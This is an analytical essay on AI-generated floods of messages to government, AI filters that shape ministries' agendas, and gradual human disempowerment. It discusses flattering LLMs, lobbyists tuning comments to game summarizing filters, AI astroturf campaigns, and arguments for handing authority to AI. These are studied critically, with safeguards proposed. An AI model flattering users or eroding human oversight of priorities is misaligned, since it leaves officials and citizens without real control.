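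In the August 2026 paper, Schmitz and colleagues identify 84 possible cases, in 11 countries, of AI changing demand for services. They started with 2,288 services that an LLM had suggested and kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Fifty cases involved more requests, 76 more complex ones, and 42 both. In 87 percent of the cases, people used LLMs to write text and generally handled the rest of the process themselves.

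Schmitz and colleagues argue that any explanation other than AI would have to show why many independent sources wrongly blamed it. This claim is a little too strong, because the sources may not be independent. Officials read the same news stories about AI, and an agency that wants fees or a bigger budget has a reason to blame it. Some surges also began before ChatGPT, and only 25 cases have figures for volume over time. Schmitz and colleagues say that their data can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused, and they call the effects so far moderate.

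According to the paper, the near-term risk is likely to be greatest where a successful request is worth money and difficult paperwork used to keep people away, as with tax returns and court claims. By that reasoning, flooding should be less of a problem for an environment ministry's ordinary mail than for a benefits office, unless an organized campaign targets the ministry.

Such a campaign may have reached the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against a plan to phase out gas appliances, after the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing it. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from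 AI*, the agency contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. Even if the five were typical, the sample is so small that the true share of senders who had not sent a comment could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The agency did not definitively conclude that AI wrote the emails. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that legislators have asked for an investigation.

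Nobody has shown that the emails changed the result, though one switched vote would have produced a tie. Agencies are not supposed to count comments as votes. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, says in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) that the number of comments does not affect an administration's final decision. It can still affect what staff have time to read.

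### Two ways to overload the loop

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop of input, processing and feedback. In the valley, residents' letters are the input. The ministry processes them by sorting them and deciding what to do. Its public answer is the feedback, which helps residents judge whether to accept the decision, challenge it or write again.

"Congested bureaucracy" is the draft's term for what happens when government receives more messages than it can process. The effort of writing used to keep the volume of mail within what staff could handle. AI removes much of that effort, but officials' time is still limited. Each sender has a reason to send more to get noticed, and when all of them do, everyone waits longer. Even a small increase can cause long delays. If an office can handle 1,000 letters a week and receives 1,100, it has a backlog of 5,200 after a year,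 and a new letter waits more than five weeks.

An "epistemic flood" occurs when plausible material becomes much easier to produce than to check. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and led to a multistate investigation. This imbalance also matters for filters that monitor news and websites. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of sampled pages published since ChatGPT's release. An AI-written page may be accurate, but a filter could mistake ten pages based on one rumor for ten independent sources. In Jones and Baumgartner's model, an index loses much of its protection against extreme values when its sources aren't independent.

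Neither problem requires a model to misbehave. A million accurate, polite letters would still overwhelm a ministry.

### One thousand letters, then ten thousand

A ministry might receive 1,000 sincere letters in a month, 50 of them (5 percent) about a new problem with contaminated wells. If 9,000 generated letters on other subjects also arrive, the share about wells falls to 0.5 percent, and a filter that reports only themes above 1 percent no longer reports the problem. A problem now needs more than 100 letters to be reported, where before it needed more than 10.

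Using a fixed number instead of a percentage helps only partly. If the filter reports every theme with at least 40 letters, the wells stay in the report, but 30 subjects with 300 generated letters each would all rank above them.

Grouping duplicates works better. If the software recognizes 30 campaigns and counts each once, the total falls to 1,030 and the wells' share recovers to 4.9 percent. Schneier on Security's *AI Could Shore Up Democracy* notes that a council of US federal data officers recommended tools of this kind in 2021. Duplicates were easy to spot in the FCC's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, where only 6 percent of 21.7 million comments were unique. LLMs can make them harder to spot by wording every letter differently, but even imperfect grouping would help. Removing about 5,000 of the 9,000 generated letters would bring the wells' share back to 1 percent.

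However, grouping can hide a real problem. Letters from fifty neighbors describing the same smell may look like a campaign, especially if they all used the same chatbot. If the software also counted these letters as one item, the wells would make up 1 of 981 items, or about 0.1 percent, less than during the flood. A safer report would group similar letters but also include how many different people sent them and where they live.

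Deleting every letter that looks AI-written would be worse. If 18 percent of the residents had help from AI, the ministry would lose nine of the 50 letters about wells. The software might also miss most of the generated letters. In a study that Georgetown Law cites, paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. If the software caught only 4.6 percent of the generated letters, nearly 8,600 would still get through.

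### Writing for the filter

Lobbyists who know that software will read their comments first have a reason to write for the software. They can run drafts through commercial LLMs like those that agencies use and keep the version whose main point survives in the summary. Charities can do this too, and it doesn't require false claims. But a company can afford to test hundreds of versions, while a resident complaining about bad water probably writes once. If many agencies use the same model, wording that gets a point into one agency's summary may do the same at all of them.

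*All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested which features of a comment affect its summary. The researchers took 182 real comments on American regulations, changed the sender's name and occupation, and had eight LLMs summarize each version. When the sender was listed as a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, the summary kept less of the comment's meaning and used simpler language. Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent. The test could detect differences as small as about 0.04 standard deviations, so the occupation effect could be consistent but small.

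The results on writing quality are more encouraging. Spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference, while the substance of the argument mattered. A filter like that would not penalize the well driller for bad spelling, and it would give lobbyists a reason to improve their arguments. But people can easily invent an occupation, and if an agency removed occupations before summarizing, it would lose the useful fact that a vet reported the sick calves.

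### People who could not write before

The same reduction in effort also helps people who found it too hard to write to government. In a survey experiment, Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, had participants draft public comments with and without an LLM. AI made writing easier and improved the comments' quality ratings at every level of education, but it did not improve people's understanding of the policy. That is a serious limitation for someone commenting on a technical rule, but less so for someone reporting a problem they already know firsthand, such as a smell in their water.

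Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in complaints from areas with less education (19.9 percent, compared with 17.4 percent elsewhere). AI use was lower in rural areas (10.9 percent) than in highly urbanized ones (18.2 percent), so rural areas might benefit later than cities.

Contacting an institution does not guarantee results. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says that people without lawyers still very rarely win their cases. Georgetown Law replies that these litigants lose slightly less often and settle slightly more often than before ChatGPT, and objects to treating them as a burden on the courts. A letter can still help set the agenda even if its author gets nothing, because it may be the one that reveals the problem.

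### Fees, identity checks and more readers

Schmitz and colleagues divide governments' possible responses into reducing demand and increasing capacity. Governments had responded in 56 percent of the cases the researchers studied. They introduced AI tools in 25 percent, added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 17 percent, and made small changes to the service in 15 percent. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked comments from some internet addresses in a consultation.

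Obstacles are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, but they deter poor and less digitally skilled people most. A $10 fee would barely affect a company sending one carefully tested comment, but it could stop many of the 50 residents from writing. California's proposed SB 1159 would instead let agencies ignore comments from AI systems, though agencies would still have to decide how to treat a letter that a resident wrote with a chatbot's help.

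Schmitz and colleagues recommend checking in advance which services are most exposed, adding digital identity to them, and clarifying which responses are legal. Digital identity would let a ministry limit the number of letters per person without charging anyone, though it would not make the letters shorter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also suggest online platforms where people vote on short statements, which are harder to flood than open comment systems. But someone would first have to submit a statement about the wells, and participants from elsewhere would have to take an interest in the valley.

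Adding AI readers may only move the backlog elsewhere, which is why Simon's test counts what a system passes on to others. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes this problem in Congress, where AI drafts legislation quickly but the number of experts who can turn those drafts into sound law stays about the same.

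## Whether humans keep control over collective priorities

A minister can keep the legal right to make every decision and still lose most of the say over which problems reach them. Who signs a government's documents therefore doesn't reliably show who sets its priorities.

### A two-part test of control

Measuring how much control people have over collective priorities takes two numbers. Responsiveness is how much the agenda changes when only the priorities of the public or its representatives change. Filter dependence is how much the agenda changes when only the filter changes. People have more control when responsiveness is higher and filter dependence is lower.

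Suppose water quality takes up 5 percent of an environment ministry's agenda and voters want it to take up 15 percent. If its share rises to 11 percent over the next year, the agenda has moved 6 of the 10 points voters wanted, so responsiveness is 0.6. To measure filter dependence, the ministry could run one month's messages through its usual software and another supplier's model, with the same instructions. If four of the top ten problems differ, dependence appears to be 0.4. But an LLM's output varies by chance, so the ministry should also run its usual software twice. If one of the top ten problems differs between the two runs, only about three of the four differences come from the change of model.

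A different list changes the agenda only as far as officials follow it, and they may follow it more over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so a test at launch doesn't capture its later influence. Suppose a new model scores a problem 4 points higher than the old one. An official who moves their own score a fifth of the way toward the software's would raise it by 0.8 points. If the official moves four-fifths of the way two years later, the same change of model would raise it by 3.2 points, so the ministry would have to repeat the test.

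It would also have to keep track of who changed what, to distinguish responsiveness from filter dependence. A change in the list is responsiveness if it happens because ministers told the software to give severity more weight, but filter dependence if it happens because a supplier updated the model overnight.

Neither number has an obvious acceptable level, so the best comparison is with people doing the same work. Two teams of clerks would also produce different lists. Elections did not change agendas much before AI either, judging by the British monarch's speeches to Parliament, where most of the largest shifts in priorities came after a government's first year.

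Low filter dependence does not by itself show that humans control the agenda. A ministry that followed a fifty-year-old rule book would score zero on both filter dependence and responsiveness. High responsiveness can also be misleading, because people's priorities depend on what they have heard. If nobody outside a valley learns that its wells are contaminated, voters elsewhere won't ask for action, and an agenda that ignores the wells will still match their wishes.

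It also matters whether a government can reverse its decision to delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human influence as the practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both that influence and every realistic way to restore it. Two ministries could have the same scores today, but the one that still has staff who can read the mail is much safer.

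### Older accounts of power through information

The idea that people who prepare information gain power is much older than LLMs. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon described one version of it, which they called uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion, and everyone further along has to build on it. For example, a county laboratory might report one reading over the limit, with a margin of error. The drinking-water unit writes "contamination found", and the minister reads "pollution incident". No large organization could work without some of this, but an AI summary removes the doubts from 40,000 messages in one step.

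In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that researchers looked for power only where somebody made a decision and overlooked "nondecision-making", which means manipulating values, myths or procedures so that only "safe" issues come up. If a solvent manufacturer persuaded the ministry to count only complaints with laboratory evidence, the wells might never come up, and researchers would have no vote to study.

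An AI filter can have the same effect without anyone intending it. That would not be power under Bachrach and Baratz's definition, which requires a conflict of values and someone who complies for fear of a penalty. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that their concept fails to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. The distinction matters in practice because the ministry needs to find the person responsible if someone rigged a weight in the ranking formula, but needs to test the model if it just handles unusual letters badly. Filter dependence covers both problems, so the ministry also needs a record of who chose the weights.

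Bachrach and Baratz also help explain why approval rates are weak evidence of control. They point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept doesn't have power over Congress just because they all pass. Likewise, a minister who approves 98 percent of an AI system's recommendations may be deferring to the system, or the system may be recommending what the minister already wanted. To find out which, somebody has to change either the recommendations or the minister's priorities and see whether the other changes too.

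Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turn the problem into a model. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In the model, a boss and a subordinate both look into possible projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the project she likes best. An uninformed boss accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because a guess would probably be worse. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The outcomes therefore have these probabilities:

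- the boss has real authority: E
- the subordinate has real authority: (1 − E) × e
- nothing happens: (1 − E) × (1 − e)

If the boss's favorite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favorite is worth a fraction α of that on average, her expected benefit before the cost of her own effort is

B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α]

Suppose a diligent minister has an E of 0.5 and staff with an e of 0.8. In practice, the minister decides 50 percent of the time and the staff 40 percent. An AI filter then raises e to 0.95, but the minister now reads little except its summaries, so E falls to 0.1. The minister now decides only 10 percent of the time, and the filter and the people who run it decide about 86 percent. If α is 0.9, the minister's expected benefit still rises slightly, from 0.86 to 0.87 of B. If α is 0.7, it falls from 0.78 to 0.70.

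So a minister can sensibly give up most real authority, provided the filter's priorities are close to the minister's own. But a minister who has stopped reading the original messages may not notice when those priorities diverge. Unlike the subordinate in the model, an LLM has no career to protect, but its training, its supplier's defaults or a badly chosen weight can also lower α.

Leaders had limited control over government decisions before AI. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. They list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and governments have always had plenty of both.

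### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI could reduce a government's authority to a formality, as ministers and secretaries did with the authority of Chinese emperors. The ruler keeps the right to decide (which Niu calls *auctoritas*), while the capacity to govern (*potestas*) moves to whoever handles the information.

The cause is what Niu calls the verification gap, which opens when checking a document becomes much harder than approving it. For example, a minister who receives 30 polished drafts a day could approve them all in an hour at two minutes each, but reconstructing the evidence behind them at three hours each would take 90 hours. Niu uses three dynasties to show how an intermediary can exploit this gap.

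| Dynasty | Who gained control | How | Niu's parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | The chancellor Zhao Gao | Made honesty dangerous | Models that learn from human ratings to agree with the user |
| Tang | Eunuchs who carried documents | Chose which reports the emperor saw first | Search software that selects documents for an LLM |
| Ming | Secretaries who drafted replies | Made approval easier than rewriting | Fluent AI-written drafts |

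Zhao Gao wanted to know whether officials would obey him in a revolt. He brought a deer to the Second Emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials present what it was. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted, and after that the officials were terrified of him.

The comparison with flattering LLMs is loose, because the Qin officials sided with the chancellor against a ruler who could see the deer for himself, while a flattering LLM sides with its user. The Qin court also needed protection for honest officials, whereas a minister can often reduce an LLM's flattery by asking for advice without revealing a preference.

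The Tang case is closer to an AI filter. After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to prioritize some reports and delay others. They could sometimes influence a decision without falsifying anything. If a report of famine reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in his decision. Search software can have a similar effect when it passes only the ten best matches to an LLM and the well driller's letter ranks eleventh.

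In 1380, the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself. But no emperor could answer all the mail alone, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor could approve or replace with his own in red ink. The dynasty's official history describes emperors approving whatever the secretaries proposed. Removing one powerful intermediary had created the need for another, and a ministry that bans AI summaries without hiring more readers risks the same result.

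These cases show that control can move this way, but not how often it does. Niu chose them because each illustrates one mechanism clearly, and does not compare them with rulers who had similar paperwork and kept control. Qing emperors, for example, received confidential reports directly from selected officials, which let them check what the regular bureaucracy told them.

### Do fewer recorded failures mean fewer failures?

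Niu also looks for a modern sign of the trap. If capable, digitized governments absorb failures internally, fewer failures should become public. Niu tests this in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports and similar sources, lists any incident for a given country and year. The main predictor is the country's score the previous year on a United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1. The model compares each country with itself over time and allows for a steady trend.

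A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. With only ten countries, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1 point. In a second model, the odds of a recorded incident fell by almost half, but only six countries contributed to that estimate. The United Nations publishes the index every two years, so the 80 observations include only about 40 separate scores.

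Niu does not restrict the incidents to government AI, and better online tax forms seem unlikely to hide a self-driving car crash. The records also depend on who reports what. In the appendix, coordinated market economies (a category that usually includes Germany) were about 30 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident than liberal ones, after adjusting for population, income and urbanization. Most liberal market economies are English-speaking, so part of the gap may come from where the database's contributors look for news.

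Suppose the pattern is real. It could still mean that digitized governments make fewer mistakes, as Niu acknowledges. The expected number of recorded failures is

actual failures × share that becomes public

A country that averages 100 failures a year, of which 5 percent become public, averages 5 recorded failures a year. So does a country that averages 50 failures, of which 10 percent become public. If failures happen independently, the two countries also have the same chance of a year with no recorded failures.

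Niu found no link between online services and the incident rate once at least one incident had become public, and thinks this fits hidden failures better than improved safety. But the rate depends on the same product, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Niu also describes this estimate as covering only years with a recorded incident, but it uses all 80 observations.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to measure failures directly. An independent laboratory could test 500 randomly chosen wells in each of several regions. Fewer complaints in regions with better digital services would be a sign of good government if those regions also had fewer bad wells. If they had just as many, failures would be going unreported.

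Niu's best evidence for hidden failure comes from two scandals. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. In the Netherlands, risk-scoring software marked parents who claimed childcare benefits as possible frauds. Both countries scored very highly on digital government, and the harm built up for a long time before it became a public controversy. These cases show that serious harm can go unnoticed by the public, but not how often this happens, because mistakes that officials found and corrected early would not have become scandals. The mechanism is plausible, but the cross-country data add very little support for it.

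### Governments that need their citizens less

So far, the worry has been that leaders don't learn about problems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry instead that leaders may have less reason to care. They argue that citizens influence the state explicitly, through elections and consultations, and implicitly, because the state needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They think the implicit influence may matter more, and that AI could erode it without any sudden takeover.

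If AI did most of the work in an economy, governments could raise most of their revenue from AI profits and would lose one reason to keep the population healthy and educated. If AI ran the police and the army, there would be no human officers or soldiers to refuse an order. If AI wrote and interpreted the law, people might no longer understand it well enough to challenge it. Governments would still have strong reasons to adopt AI, because rival states would be adopting it and because software is cheaper than officials and less likely to resist instructions. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly asked AI which laws to pass, and oversight boards might need more AI to review the systems already in use.

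Even a perfect filter could then fail to get a problem addressed. The minister might hear about the wells on the first day and do nothing, because the government no longer needed the valley's workers or taxes.

The main evidence for this is an analogy with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, which it built before it found the oil. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet democratic politicians pay close attention to them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while whoever runs the state respects the results, and that humans run it today. The disagreement is largely about whether elections would still bind a government that could function without its voters' cooperation.

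*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs, suggests that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces anyone. If those teams' output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person is still involved. The study also notes that deferring to AI is not a problem in itself, which fits Aghion and Tirole's model.

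Sahoo connects gradual disempowerment to attention and argues that each crisis makes human deliberation look slow, so institutions delegate more to AI. Sahoo's simulation puts the point of no return 15 to 20 years away without safeguards and 25 to 35 years away with the usual ones. Both ranges depend on the model's rates of skill loss, which are weakly supported, so they are not forecasts.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, as if nobody would organize against a loss of influence. New technology has often provoked conflict, and people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden turns instead of a smooth decline, and suggests that the biggest disruptions could come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced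 AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to notice and coordinate because companies could use their growing economic power to influence both the government and public opinion. Jedlička could point to some existing resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community. But a ranking formula inside a ministry is much harder to see than a data center, so Jedlička's objection may be weakest for the kind of AI that affects agendas least visibly.

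### How AI could strengthen elected officials

There is a good case that AI will give elected leaders more control. They have always depended on staff, who can be wrong, self-interested or too close to an industry. The American officials who treated the environmental harm from pesticides as irrelevant are one example. Courts and legislatures also depend on the agencies they are supposed to check. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical case about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Stevens was in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, who accepts a subordinate's proposal.

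Caputo argues that American government has been in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887. Agencies need expertise to deal with new technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to understand. The usual response has been more paperwork, which makes the system harder to follow. A recent change to one number in the fine-particle pollution limit took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. AI could help agencies process the comments, and help judges, legislators and the public question a record of that size at a reasonable cost.

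A ministry can also test an AI filter by running last year's messages through it again, changing the weight given to one criterion, and seeing how the resulting list changes. A clerk can't repeat the work in the same way, because they would remember what happened after the first reading. To rerun the filter, the ministry has to keep the messages, the instructions and the exact version of the model, which the supplier may withdraw. The rerun shows only how the two lists differ, not which one is better.

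Caputo proposes legal rules that would make such checks routine. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, testing and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new public process. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI properly. An agency could adapt the rule on updates to AI that helps set agendas. Before each update, it would run an archive through the new version and require a minister's approval if, say, more than two of the top twenty problems changed. Caputo's case for the legal rules rests on legal history and on what AI can do, not on a trial.

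Better detection could strengthen a parliament against both ministries and lobbies. A committee that ran its own filter on the letters about the wells could find what the ministry had missed and notice what an industry brief had left out. But Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a possible drawback. An informed boss ignores a subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate's reward for extra effort is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the chance that the boss is informed. If the committee's E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the ministry's incentive to look for problems halves. If the ministry's own chance of finding a given problem, e, then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the chance that anyone finds it drops from 84 to 76 percent.

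The benefit also depends on who gets the tools and the data. If a government uses an excellent filter but refuses to share the original messages with parliament, it strengthens ministers but not legislators.

### A dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that relied partly on unnamed sources, described some employees of the AI company Anthropic as thinking that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Amodei had said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. Alexandr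 Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have agency over the future.

Castro reported that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its story. Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

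Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a drug. An agenda filter is hard to classify because sorting a month's mail is a task that software can complete without supervision, but the result helps determine what the government works on.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Random samples of the original messages have the firmest basis, because their reliability can be calculated. If staff read 300 randomly chosen messages that the software filed as routine and find no serious problem, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such messages contain one. Sampling is therefore a good way to check whether a filter fails often, but a ministry would need another way to find 60 letters among 40,000.

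Source tracing, which links each sentence in a summary to the original letter, helps only if the letter supports the sentence. Niu cites a 2024 study in which commercial legal research tools made false or unsupported statements about 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. Newer tools may well do better.

To catch omissions as well, Niu proposes keeping a log of the documents that the software found but excluded, with a standard reason for each, such as "duplicate" or "too long". Nobody could read tens of thousands of entries, but staff could count them by place and reason. If one valley had an unusual number of exclusions, it would be worth following up by phone.

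People can use a right of challenge only if they know there is something to challenge. The welfare recipients in Australia knew about the debts against them and still found them very hard to contest. The well driller wouldn't even know there was anything to contest. A ministry could make the right of challenge in Reboot Democracy's essay workable by telling each sender how the software had classified their message and inviting corrections. The vet might then reply that the letter about sick calves was really about water. The ministry would also need a way to handle automated corrections, or it would have another large volume of mail to read.

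A policy brief by Fourie and colleagues sets out the CRAFT principles: control, rigor, accountability, fairness and transparency. Officials who follow them would choose their own models and data, check output against original sources, name a person who answers for each decision, look for groups the model underrepresents, and disclose how they used AI. The brief reports no test of whether the principles work. The most useful requirement for keeping control may be that institutions stay able to do the work without the model. A ministry could check this by turning the software off for one week every quarter and seeing whether staff can still produce a sensible list of problems.

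Regular practice would also address Sahoo's objection that safeguards fail because they depend on the same human skills that delegation weakens. Sahoo also proposes protecting budgets for preventing problems and always leaving some decisions to human deliberation, even if this is inefficient. Niu wants mandatory pauses before important approvals, an independent team that can block the release of an AI system, and a written counterargument to the system's initial output. The experiments on officials give some support to having people form a judgment before they see AI advice, but they don't show that a pause helps someone who has already read it.

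### Two filters that each miss 10 percent

In a 1969 article on redundancy, the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping government agencies, which reformers usually saw as waste. He argued that a system with overlapping parts can be more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the parts fail independently.

Suppose a ministry uses two filters, and each misses a fraction p of serious problems. If the correlation between their misses is ρ (rho), the chance that both miss the same problem is

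p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10 percent and 200 serious problems a year, the results are:

| Errors of the two filters | Problems both miss | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 2 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| Identical | 10% | 20 |

A second filter thus prevents 90 percent of the first one's misses if their errors are independent, but only 45 percent if the errors correlate at 0.5. A much less accurate filter can be the better backup. If field inspectors miss 40 percent of problems, but for reasons unrelated to the software's mistakes, the two together miss only 4 percent. With a second LLM that misses 10 percent and has errors correlated at 0.5, the combined miss rate would be 5.5 percent. Local newspapers, opposition legislators and inspectors who can call the minister directly may therefore be worth keeping even when AI outperforms each of them.

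Adding a second filter increases the number of false alarms, though, and the increase is largest when the two filters' errors are independent, which is also when the second filter is most useful. Suppose each filter wrongly flags 10 percent of 950 harmless cases, and staff check every case that either one flags. Staff would check 95 false alarms if the filters are identical, about 138 if their errors correlate at 0.5, and about 181 if their errors are independent.

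A ministry can't assume that two suppliers' models will make independent errors, since models from different companies have had trouble with the same material. It could estimate how much the errors overlap by adding test letters about invented problems to the mail and counting how many both filters miss. Some should be as rambling as the driller's letter.
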